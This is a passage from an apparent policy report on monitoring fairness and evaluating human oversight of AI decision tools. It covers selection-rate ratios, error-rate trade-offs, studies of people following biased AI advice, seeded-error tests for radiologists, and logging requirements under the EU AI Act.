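The deadlines start only once the provider becomes aware of an incident, which depends on what overseers report. In the hiring example, a manager can ignore an unreliable score and assess the applicant herself. If she tells nobody, the provider may never learn that the transcription is failing, and other employers will keep using the same scores. Harmless errors that overseers catch do not count as serious incidents, although they often have the same cause as harmful ones. A common standard could require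 deployers to send providers regular counts of corrected errors and the triggers that revealed them.

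## Fairness monitoring

Fairness monitoring is meant to reveal who is harmed by the errors that remain in a system, which a count of corrected errors does not show. For example, an employer could fix most of the garbled transcripts in its hiring tool and still turn down second-language speakers more often than other applicants. A standard that requires fairness monitoring has to specify which differences between groups matter, and whether to look for them in the system's output or in the final decisions.

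### Selection rates, error rates and calibration

The simplest measure is the selection-rate ratio:

selection-rate ratio = share of group B selected ÷ share of group A selected

If an employer invites 30% of the men who apply and 24% of the women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.8. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, a study of a Danish job portal, Kaya and Bogers (2026) point out that this threshold is an American rule of thumb and may not suit the EU.

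An employer can calculate the ratio on the day it sends the invitations, because it doesn't need to know who would have done the job well. For the same reason, the ratio cannot show whether the rejected applicants were qualified.

Error rates take this into account:

true-positive rate = qualified people selected ÷ all qualified people

false-positive rate = unqualified people selected ÷ all unqualified people

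A system has equal error rates, or "equalised odds", if both rates are the same in every group. For the CT tool, "qualified" means the patient has a bleed and "selected" means the tool flags the scan. The most important comparison is the share of bleeds that the tool finds in each group. The selection-rate ratio would make little sense here because bleeds are more common in older patients, so the tool should flag their scans more often.

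Calibration, which the CT tool's confidence scores also need, should hold within each group as well as overall. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use z for the probability that a score gives someone of being a positive case, such as a qualified applicant. A score that is calibrated within each group then satisfies

share of positives among people in group A with score z = share of positives among people in group B with score z = z

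Suppose that 70% of the men with a fit score of 70% would perform well, but 85% of the women with the same score would. The hiring manager would then underestimate the women, even if she treated equal scores equally.

Checking error rates or calibration is harder in hiring than for head scans, because an employer sees only how the people it hires perform and never learns how many good applicants it rejected.

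### Why the measures conflict

The *base rate* is the share of a group that really is positive, such as the share of applicants who are qualified. When base rates differ between groups, a system generally can't satisfy all of these measures at once.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each apply for a job. In group A, 500 applicants are qualified, but in group B only 200 are, perhaps because fewer could afford the relevant training. The table compares two imaginary tools. A recommendation from the first tool is equally reliable in both groups, which is the closest a yes-or-no tool can come to calibration. The second tool has equal error rates across the groups.

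| | Equal reliability: A | Equal reliability: B | Equal error rates: A | Equal error rates: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants recommended | 500 | 200 | 500 | 320 |
| Qualified applicants among them | 400 | 160 | 400 | 160 |
| Share of recommendations that are right | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Selection-rate ratio, B to A | | 0.40 | | 0.64 |

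With the first tool, an unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to get a recommendation as one from group B. The second tool removes that advantage, but half of its recommendations in group B are now wrong, and managers may learn to distrust them. Both tools have selection-rate ratios well below 0.8.

A short formula shows why better engineering does not remove the conflict. Let p be the base rate, v the share of recommendations that are right, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate. Then

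FPR = TPR × p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v

If two groups have the same TPR and the same v but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the tool recommends no unqualified applicants (v = 1) or no qualified ones (TPR = 0). Kleinberg et al. proved a similar result for scores.

Their paper was partly a response to the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. Critics found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as higher-risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly labelled white defendants as lower-risk more often. Its defenders replied that a given score meant roughly the same risk of reoffending for both groups. Both sides could be right because the two groups had different recorded rates of reoffending.

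Someone therefore has to choose a measure. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) observes that the Act requires attention to discriminatory effects but names no metric. The paper proposes that users select criteria to suit the application and that a public dashboard display the results. Publication would help, but an organisation that chooses its own measure can choose the one on which it does best. For example, the provider of the first tool in the table could truthfully advertise equal reliability and an equal true-positive rate.

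Sector standards would work better if they named the main fairness measure for each kind of decision and required organisations to report the others as well. For hiring, the selection-rate ratio is a practical warning sign because employers have the data. For diagnosis, the proportion of disease cases detected in each group matters more. Choosing a main measure means judging which harm is worse, so the people affected should have a say.

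### Monitoring the final decision

A tool can pass the chosen measure and still be part of an unfair process. Suppose the hiring tool recommends 300 of 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, so an audit of the model finds a perfect ratio of 1. Reviewers then overturn 10% of the recommendations in the first group and 30% in the second.

| | First group | Second group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
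| Recommended by the tool | 300 | 300 | 1.00 |
| Overturned by reviewers | 30 | 90 | |
| Invited | 270 | 210 | 0.78 |

The gap arises entirely after the model makes its recommendations. An audit of the final invitations would reveal the gap but not its source, so the employer needs to measure both stages. Comparing how often reviewers overturn recommendations in each group is especially informative, because the difference in those rates is about six times its standard error (the typical size of chance variation), while the difference in invitation rates is about three times its standard error.

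The gap does not prove that the reviewers are prejudiced. The tool may have recommended weaker applicants from the second group, for example because it misread their qualifications, and the reviewers may have corrected this. To find out, someone has to read a sample of the overturned and accepted cases from both groups.

Developers could also try to allow for reviewers' behaviour when designing a tool. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) estimates when judges in Virginia followed a tool introduced in 2002 to identify low-risk people whom they might keep out of prison. It uses data on 22,433 sentencing events involving 206 judges, and simulates how fair their decisions would be with different advice. The simulation assumes that judges would respond to a new tool as they did to the old one. They might not, so a court that adopted such a tool would still have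 to monitor the sentences.

### Experiments with biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct a biased system. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a summer 2023 experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a game that measured whether they repaid a loan. The professionals earned more if the people they chose had done well.

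About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received advice from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the bias against men disappeared but the bias in favour of Germans remained. With the generic model, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. They followed both models equally readily, so the warning did not make them noticeably more careful with the biased one.

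The professionals in the experiment didn't follow either model very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The generic model still reversed the direction of the gender bias in their choices, although a log with so many overrides would suggest independent judgment. The professionals' stated preferences also affected their choices, to the same degree with or without AI. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

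People followed biased advice much more closely in a University of Washington experiment. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people recruited online in the United States. For each decision, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Two were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. An attentive participant therefore had to choose more candidates from one group than the other. The table shows the estimated probability that participants chose more white candidates.

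| Simulated AI advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 9% | 14% |

The moderate bias was based on preferences measured in three language models, and participants reproduced it almost exactly. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-white candidates.

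The design probably made participants unusually likely to agree with the AI, because the candidates were equally good, participants earned nothing extra for choosing well, and agreeing was an easy way to break a tie. In the European experiment, applicants differed in income, education and interview scores, which gave the professionals more reasons to disagree with the AI. But ties are common in real hiring too, and a small bias can decide many of them.

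Earlier experiments found that people can introduce bias when they use algorithmic advice. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) asked online participants to predict the risk that criminal defendants posed before trial. Seeing a risk score led participants to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants. Their predictions were also less accurate than the score, and they could not judge the score's accuracy.

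A second experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020), separated people's estimates of risk from their decisions. With a risk score, the 2,140 participants estimated risk more accurately, but they also became more sensitive to increases in risk when deciding whom to detain, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. An audit of the score's accuracy would have missed this, because the score had changed how people weighed risk against liberty. The participants were members of the public, but the paper cites several studies in which judges with risk scores treated Black defendants more harshly than similar white defendants.

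### Field studies of recruiting and child welfare

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, gives its recruiters an AI-generated list of candidates for each vacancy. They can use the list, search the CV database themselves, or do both. Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. They compared how often recruiters contacted the women and men whose CVs were available.

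| How candidates were chosen | Women-to-men ratio |
|---|---|
| AI alone (hypothetical) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters choosing from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters searching without the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters using the list and then searching | 0.85 |

Recruiters and the AI together produced a more balanced selection than either did alone. However, recruiters chose when to use the AI's list, and they may have skipped it for certain kinds of job. The AI's suggestions were slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters used them (0.71) than for all vacancies (0.70), so the kinds of job may explain part of the difference. The ratio also covers everyone in the database rather than equally qualified candidates.

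In child welfare, selection is a burden because officials investigate the selected family. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* that the tool alone would have selected 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool selected 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

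The workers clearly moderated the tool's effect. But before the county introduced the tool, they had selected 50.5% of Black children and 42.7% of white children, a gap of 7.8 points. The workers and the tool together changed that gap very little. The result also depends on good records. After the original study, the county supplied corrected data, which hardly changed the racial gaps but reversed a finding that the tool was more accurate than the workers.

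A randomised trial in another American county gives more direct evidence. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied 4,681 children whose cases went to teams of social workers with or without access to a risk score. Teams with access could consult the score but did not have to follow it. Among children with below-median scores, teams without access investigated Black children far more often than other children, while teams with access investigated the two groups at similar rates. Hospital admissions for injuries also fell by 21% across all children.

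Only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the comparisons included as few as 23 of them. The estimates for Black children are therefore too imprecise to rule out that some who needed an investigation did not get one. Earlier versions of the paper also reported a highly significant reduction in health disparities, but that result came from a software error. Since both child-welfare studies needed corrections, a standard should require organisations to keep their data in a form that lets someone else repeat the calculation.

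### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compare the final decision with different baselines. In several studies, the outcome fell between what people chose alone and what the tool recommended. Overseers then reduce the tool's bias if it is more biased than they are, and add bias if it is less biased. The Allegheny workers look like an effective safeguard when their decisions are compared with the tool's recommendations, but not when compared with their own earlier decisions. A monitoring report should therefore include both comparisons if the organisation has data from before it introduced the system.

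The overseers also had different information. Child-welfare workers knew about the current allegation, which the risk scores did not fully capture, so they had sound reasons to depart from the scores. Wilson and colleagues deliberately gave their participants no such reason. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from recruiters, whereas the European experiment displayed gender and nationality prominently.

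An employer cannot learn from these studies whether its own managers will correct its tool. Green and Chen argue that anyone who uses risk scores should evaluate the scores' effects in practice instead of relying on their theoretical potential, and the later evidence supports this view.

### What a monitoring requirement would contain

Gaudeul and colleagues recommend regularly monitoring overrides and outcomes. Professionals they interviewed also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. Without it, a reviewer can't know which overrides the employer considers legitimate. The table presents this advice as a requirement for the hiring tool, with illustrative figures.

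| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Groups | First language, sex, age band and ethnicity, with combinations where numbers allow |
| Measures | Selection-rate ratio for recommendations and for invitations; share of recommendations overturned and of rejections reversed in each group |
| Data | Score, recommendation, final decision, reason and model version; group data hidden from hiring managers |
| Interval | Every quarter, and after any change to the model or the review instructions |
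| Minimum sample | 200 applicants in the smaller group; otherwise combine quarters, up to a year |
| Alarm threshold | Ratio below 0.8, or a difference in overturned recommendations that chance would produce less than once in 100 quarters |
| Responsible person | A named compliance officer, with a named deputy |
| Action | Review cases from both groups within ten working days; if no legitimate reason explains the gap, require a second recruiter for overturned recommendations or suspend the scores |

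The action should match the stage at which the gap appears. If second-language speakers receive fewer recommendations even before human review, a second recruiter who sees only overturned recommendations will not help them. The employer would have to look at the transcripts and the model. If the gap appears only after review, replacing the model would waste money.

For the CT tool, the hospital would compare the share of bleeds that the tool finds in each group, and the share that radiologists find when using it. This takes many scans because few of them show a bleed. In the sample hospital, 1,000 scans included only 50 bleeds, of which the tool left 3 unflagged. If 10 of the patients with bleeds belonged to a minority group, one additional miss would raise that group's miss rate by 10 percentage points. Hospitals would probably have to pool several years of data or share data with one another.

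### Small groups and false alarms

Chance alone can push a small group below a fixed threshold. Suppose an employer invites 30% of applicants from a very large group, and applicants from a smaller group have the same chance of being invited. If 50 people from the smaller group apply each quarter, the employer will invite 15 of them on average. The ratio of the smaller group's invitation rate to the larger group's falls below 0.8 if the employer invites 11 or fewer, which happens in about 14% of quarters under the binomial distribution. The table extends the calculation to larger groups and to a case of real disadvantage, in which the true ratio is 0.7.

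| Applicants in the smaller group | Alarm although treatment is equal | Alarm if the true ratio is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14% | 65% |
| 200 | 2.5% | 83% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 94% |

An employer that tracked ten separate groups of 50 would get at least one false alarm in about 78% of quarters. Its compliance officer might soon stop taking the alarms seriously. The employer would also miss a real disadvantage in any given group about a third of the time.

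A minimum sample of 200 reduces both problems, but it could leave the smallest minorities without protection. If only 50 people from a group apply each year, the employer would never calculate their ratio. It could instead have someone read all their rejected applications. The provider could also combine figures from many employers, which would reveal a fault in the tool but might hide one employer with biased reviewers.

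### Using sensitive data to detect bias

An organisation cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021 so that recruiters would not take it into account. Kaya and Bogers later had to infer gender from first names to measure fairness. This worked well for the 94.5% of users whose names they could classify, but names are much less reliable for inferring ethnicity or disability.

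EU data protection law generally prohibits the processing of "special category" data, such as ethnicity, health and religion, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not in this category, so employers can monitor them under the ordinary rules. The AI Act's exception for using special category data to detect and correct bias originally covered only providers of high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus, in force since July, extended the exception beyond that group. This matters for monitoring final decisions, because the provider of a hiring tool usually doesn't know whom its customers invite.

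Processing sensitive data must be strictly necessary, so an organisation must first consider whether non-sensitive or synthetic data would be enough. If it uses sensitive data, it must replace names with codes, restrict access, limit onward sharing and delete the data in good time. An organisation could use synthetic applicants to test how the model treats different accents, but not to find out how managers treated real applicants last quarter, so there is a reasonable case that monitoring managers' overrides requires real data.

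The amendment permits this monitoring but does not require it, so an employer that prefers not to know can still decline to collect the data. A standard could require organisations that claim conformity with it to collect the data, although applicants would need to be free to withhold their details. If applicants who suspect discrimination withhold their details more often, the figures will be biased too, so the employer should report how many people did not answer.

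### The objection that a fixed ratio invites gaming

An employer that knows the threshold can aim to meet it instead of treating applicants fairly. In the example with 270 and 210 invitations, inviting six more people from the second group would bring the ratio to exactly 0.8, but these could be token interviews that never lead to a job. Withdrawing eight invitations from the first group would also meet the threshold, but it would help nobody. The employer could also exclude garbled recordings from the count as "incomplete applications", which would remove many of the people whom the tool treats worst.

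A threshold can also give false reassurance. A ratio of 0.81 may hide serious discrimination in one department if other departments balance it out. Managers who correct the ratio by selecting people because of their group may also break discrimination law.

These are good reasons not to treat 0.8 as proof of fairness, but dropping the threshold would leave each employer to decide when a gap deserves attention. A standard could make the figures harder to game by defining in advance who counts as an applicant and requiring figures for each stage up to the job offer. Token interviews would then show up as a low rate of offers. The standard could also use the threshold to trigger an investigation, with no automatic penalty. Employers would then have less reason to manipulate the figures, but also less reason to correct an unfair process, so regulators would need access to the underlying records.

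## Evaluating the model and evaluating the oversight

Evaluators can test the model, the human-AI pair, or the whole oversight arrangement as an organisation runs it. A good result for one does not guarantee a good result for the others. In hiring, for example, a provider's test report usually describes the fairness and accuracy of the tool alone, whereas an employer's figures describe the combined results of the tool and the managers who use it.

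### Three objects of evaluation

| Object | Test for the CT tool | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Run the tool on scans with confirmed diagnoses | What radiologists do with its results |
| Human-AI pair | Radiologists diagnose test scans with and without the tool | Night shifts, interruptions, backlogs and escalation |
| Oversight arrangement in use | Follow real scans from the flag to the report and the later diagnosis | Which part of the arrangement caused a bad result |

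The more accurate of two models does not necessarily help its user more. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 45 of 50 bleeds. Model A finds 47, and the three it misses are among the five she misses. Model B finds only 40, but these include all five that she misses. If she accepts every correct flag and dismisses every false alarm, she finds 47 bleeds with model A and all 50 with model B, although a benchmark of the models alone would rank A higher.

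Real users do not accept every correct flag a model raises. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone outscored the doctors who could consult it.

A person and an AI system that make good decisions together may still fail to improve outcomes in practice. In the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues, experts rated clinical officers' decisions as better with AI Consult, but treatment failed about equally often with and without it.

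Researchers have studied large language models far more often than they have studied clinicians working with them. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,609 peer-reviewed clinical studies of these models up to September 2025. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten studies up to June 2025 that met its criteria and compared clinicians working with and without a model. The two reviews had different criteria, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

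### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

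| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

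People usually did better with the AI than without it, but the person and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. In decision tasks, participants chose from a fixed set of options, as a radiologist does when deciding whether a patient is bleeding. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text. Decision support in high-stakes settings mostly consists of decision tasks, where the pairs did worse.

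Two experiments with the same design show why it matters whether the person or the AI is better at the task. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI that scored 73% by itself. When they classified birds, they scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and together they scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision, so the result depended heavily on how well that person knew when to trust their own judgment.

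The average poorly predicts how any single tool will perform, because nearly all the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The baseline also puts pairs at a slight disadvantage when people and AI perform about equally well, because chance has probably raised the higher of their two scores a little. This bias is too small to explain losses as large as those in the last row of the table.

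### Studies of newer models

Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find studies of generative AI and extract their results. By 26 October they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without outlying experiments, this second effect shrank to g = −0.20 but remained statistically significant.

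Only 54 of the 451 experiments allowed the second comparison, because the others did not measure the AI's performance alone. Most of the experiments therefore can't show whether people improved on the AI's work or made it worse. The agents may also have missed or misread studies, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were also associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. Explanations could raise scores without helping people catch more errors if they make people accept more advice and that advice is mostly better than their own judgment.

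An experiment with GPT-5-mini supports this distinction. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested the model and members of the public on questions about general knowledge, long texts and deception, among other things. The model was right on 68.9% of the questions and the majority of participants on 49.9%. The majority was right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between the two answers would have reached about 78%. The best rule based on stated confidence reached 69.3%, because the model's confidence was often about as high when it was wrong as when it was right.

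Xu and colleagues then showed participants the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions it was least confident about. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. But most of the gain came from participants adopting the model's correct answers. On questions the model got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. These participants had no particular expertise, so specialists might do better.

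The clinical evidence is too limited to show how much expertise helps. Wang and colleagues could pool only two studies of diagnostic accuracy. The estimated ratio of correct diagnoses with AI to correct diagnoses without it was 1.59, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so AI could have greatly reduced or greatly increased correct diagnoses. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians using AI did not always do better than the AI.

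*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google researchers, tested an AI system that interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. The system was not allowed to give individual medical advice. It drafted a case note, a diagnosis and a message for the patient, and a physician edited the draft and approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. Independent physicians rated the resulting decisions more highly than those made when nurse practitioners, physician assistants or less experienced doctors did the interviews under the same restriction. Vedadi and colleagues note that the restriction was unfamiliar to these clinicians and probably made them look worse than they are. The rating of an approved decision also reflects both the quality of the draft and the overseer's contribution, so evaluators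 have to rate the draft before and after the physician's edits to separate the two.

### When the system is better than its overseer

Human oversight is hardest to justify when the system is right more often than the person who can overrule it. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes a lie-detection experiment in which people who saw predictions from a model with 90% accuracy were right only 76% of the time. They would have done better by following every prediction. Telling them about the model's accuracy and confidence did not close the gap.

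The only choices were "lie" and "truth", so a drop of 14 percentage points in accuracy means that people made 14 more harmful overrides than useful ones in every 100 judgments. Only ten in every 100 predictions were wrong, so at most ten overrides could have been useful, and people must have overridden between 14 and 24 correct predictions.

An override helps if the overseer is more likely than the tool to be right in the cases she overrides, even if the tool is more accurate overall. A hiring manager, for example, may judge clear recordings less accurately than the tool but garbled ones much more accurately. An employer could therefore let her override alone when she has information that the tool lacks, and ask for a second opinion on her other overrides. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to disregard or reverse an output in any particular situation, so the person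 giving the second opinion could not have the power to block an override.

Total accuracy can also be the wrong target. Suppose the CT tool alone makes 10 errors in 1,000 scans, including 5 missed bleeds, while the tool and a radiologist together make 16, including only 1 missed bleed. The pair is less accurate, but most patients would probably prefer it. Evaluators should therefore report each kind of error separately.

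An overseer may also protect against faults that did not occur in the benchmark, such as software that attaches results to the wrong patient. This is a good reason for oversight only if she would notice such faults, which evaluators can test. If she would not, and her overrides make ordinary decisions worse, the organisation should move her from checking individual outputs to work where she is more useful, such as reviewing samples of past cases and deciding when to suspend the tool.

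### Checklists and empirical tests

Authorities will need a way to check whether organisations comply with oversight rules. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to experiments. The table applies a checklist and an experiment to the CT tool.

| Requirement | Checklist item | Empirical test |
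|---|---|---|
| Awareness of automation bias | Radiologists have attended a briefing | Radiologists reject wrong results placed among right ones |
| Understanding of the tool's limits | Radiologists have completed training | Radiologists identify scans that the tool cannot read reliably |
| Ability to stop the tool | There is a stop button | Staff stop the tool and switch to the fallback within a set time |

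An auditor can complete a checklist quickly and use the same one at many hospitals. The checklist can show that a document, a course or a button exists, but not that people oversee the system effectively. The doctors in the Pakistani trial would have passed an item on training, yet many of them followed flawed advice. A longer list would not necessarily help, because there is always another detail to add about skills, shifts or working conditions.

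An empirical test can show how often overseers catch errors under the tested conditions, and it can compare designs. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, for example, doctors faced deliberate errors with or without a traffic-light cue based on ratings from three other AI models. Such tests require staff time and people who know how to run experiments. Their results may not apply to another workplace, and Langer and colleagues leave open how often organisations should repeat them after software updates or staff changes.

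They suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. This would save money, but a clear result is not much safer to rely on, as the Pakistani example shows. The risk tier would be a better trigger. Tools in the highest tiers would always need an empirical test, and tools in lower tiers would need one after warning signs such as a serious complaint.

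Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement after the fact as the best possible. The organisation should therefore write down the pass mark before the test. Setting a pass mark is harder for fairness, where people may disagree about which outputs are wrong.

### A test with seeded errors

A seeded error is a known wrong output that testers place among real ones to see whether overseers catch it. Airport security uses the same idea when it projects fictional weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. A hospital could test its CT tool as follows:

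1. The hospital chooses an error, here a bleed that the tool leaves unflagged. It defines a catch as a report that mentions the bleed, and sets the pass mark.
2. A separate team collects 60 old scans with bleeds that the tool really missed. The mix of sizes and locations should match the tool's usual misses.
3. The team adds old scans on which the tool was right, so that it can also count needless overrides.
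4. It disguises all these scans as new cases and spreads them over several months, shifts and radiologists. The radiologists know that tests take place but not when.
5. Software keeps the test reports out of patients' records and tells each radiologist about the test after she signs. Urgent real scans always come first.
6. The team counts the catches, misses and needless overrides, and investigates why each miss happened.
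7. The hospital corrects the causes and repeats the test with different scans.

Suppose the radiologists catch all 60 bleeds. If their true miss rate is m, the probability of this result is (1 − m)^60, which falls to 5% when m is about 4.9%. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 5%. One miss in 60 would raise the upper limit to about 8%, and three would raise it to about 12%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the hospital would need about 300 catches without a miss.

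Reading 60 scans at two minutes each takes only two hours, but finding 60 scans with real misses is much harder. The tool missed three bleeds per 1,000 scans in the sample hospital, so collecting 60 misses would take 20,000 scans. Hospitals would probably have to share cases or get them from the provider.

The 5% limit holds for real errors only if the seeded errors resemble them. Suppose half of the bleeds the tool misses are obvious and half are subtle, and radiologists catch all the obvious ones but overlook 40% of the subtle ones. They would overlook 20% of the tool's real misses, but if the team seeded only obvious bleeds, they would still pass with a perfect score.

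Overseers also have to behave normally during the test. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so adding 60 errors in a single afternoon would overstate how well radiologists catch them. In a hospital with 12,000 scans a year, the tool would miss about 36 bleeds anyway. Adding 60 over the year would raise the share of scans with a missed bleed to about 0.8%, which is still low.

A department's result is weak evidence of how well any one member performs. If ten radiologists each read six of the seeded scans, one who misses 30% of such bleeds still has about a 12% chance of catching all six.

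Testers should also find out how often overseers would make the same mistake without the tool. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) did this in 260 consultations between 13 family doctors and simulated patients. The AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some. Doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time when they could see the suggestions and 62.3% of the time when they could not.

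When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of cases when they could see it and 38.8% when they could not. Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, a tester might have attributed all 55.8% to over-reliance. The effect was probably closer to the difference of 17 percentage points, which could itself have been due to chance. One of the paper's authors is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. To provide a similar comparison in the CT test, a few radiologists could read the same 60 scans with the tool switched off.

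### Measures that a standard could require

*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) lists possible measures for each part of an oversight arrangement. These include overseers' knowledge and workload, the system's performance with and without oversight, the accuracy of warning tools and the time it takes to resolve a problem. Measures of knowledge and workload can help explain a bad result, but they can't show that oversight reduces harm. A standard could make four measures compulsory.

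| Measure | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Wrong outputs overridden ÷ all wrong outputs | Someone must know which outputs were wrong |
| False-override rate | Right outputs overridden ÷ all right outputs | Treats trivial and dangerous overrides alike |
| Review time | Time from opening a case to deciding it | A long review may only mean an interruption |
| Outcome | For example, late diagnoses of bleeding per 1,000 patients | Needs many cases and often a long wait |

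Short review times are more informative than long ones. A manager who rejects an applicant after eight seconds can't have watched a five-minute recording, but one who takes ten minutes may have been on the phone.

The outcome matters most and is often the hardest to measure. According to Epocrates, detecting a modest benefit in a setting like the Kenyan clinics would take more than 100,000 patients. The usual sample-size formula gives a similar figure. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.8% would take about 73,000 patients in each group, before allowing for differences between clinicians. The Swedish mammography trial was large enough to measure interval cancers, but a single hospital seldom has enough patients to do so. It should still record outcomes and contribute them to pooled studies, while relying on detection and false-override rates for its own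 decisions.

The raw override rate (the share of all outputs that people override) is easier to calculate than any of these but much less informative. The table shows three overseers who each review 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, 20 of which are wrong.

| Overseer | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Override rate | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 2 | 2% | 4 |
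| B | 2 | 18 | 2% | 36 |
| C | 20 | 80 | 10% | 80 |

Overseers A and B have the same override rate, but A removes most of the errors and B nearly doubles them. C overrides most often and does the most damage. The ideal rate also depends on how often the tool is wrong. If an update halves the tool's errors, a perfect overseer's override rate falls from 2% to 1%, and her employer might mistake this for complacency. A sudden change in the rate is worth investigating, but a standard should not set a target for it.

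### What the organisation must log

To calculate these measures, an organisation has to link each output to what the overseer did and to what later turned out to be true. The European logging draft has no general heading for the overseer's response, so an oversight standard should require these records itself:

- the case, the model version, the output, and what appeared on the screen and when;
- when the overseer opened and closed the case, and which evidence she opened;
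- her first judgment, if she made one before seeing the output, and her final decision;
- her reason for agreeing or disagreeing;
- any escalation, with its result;
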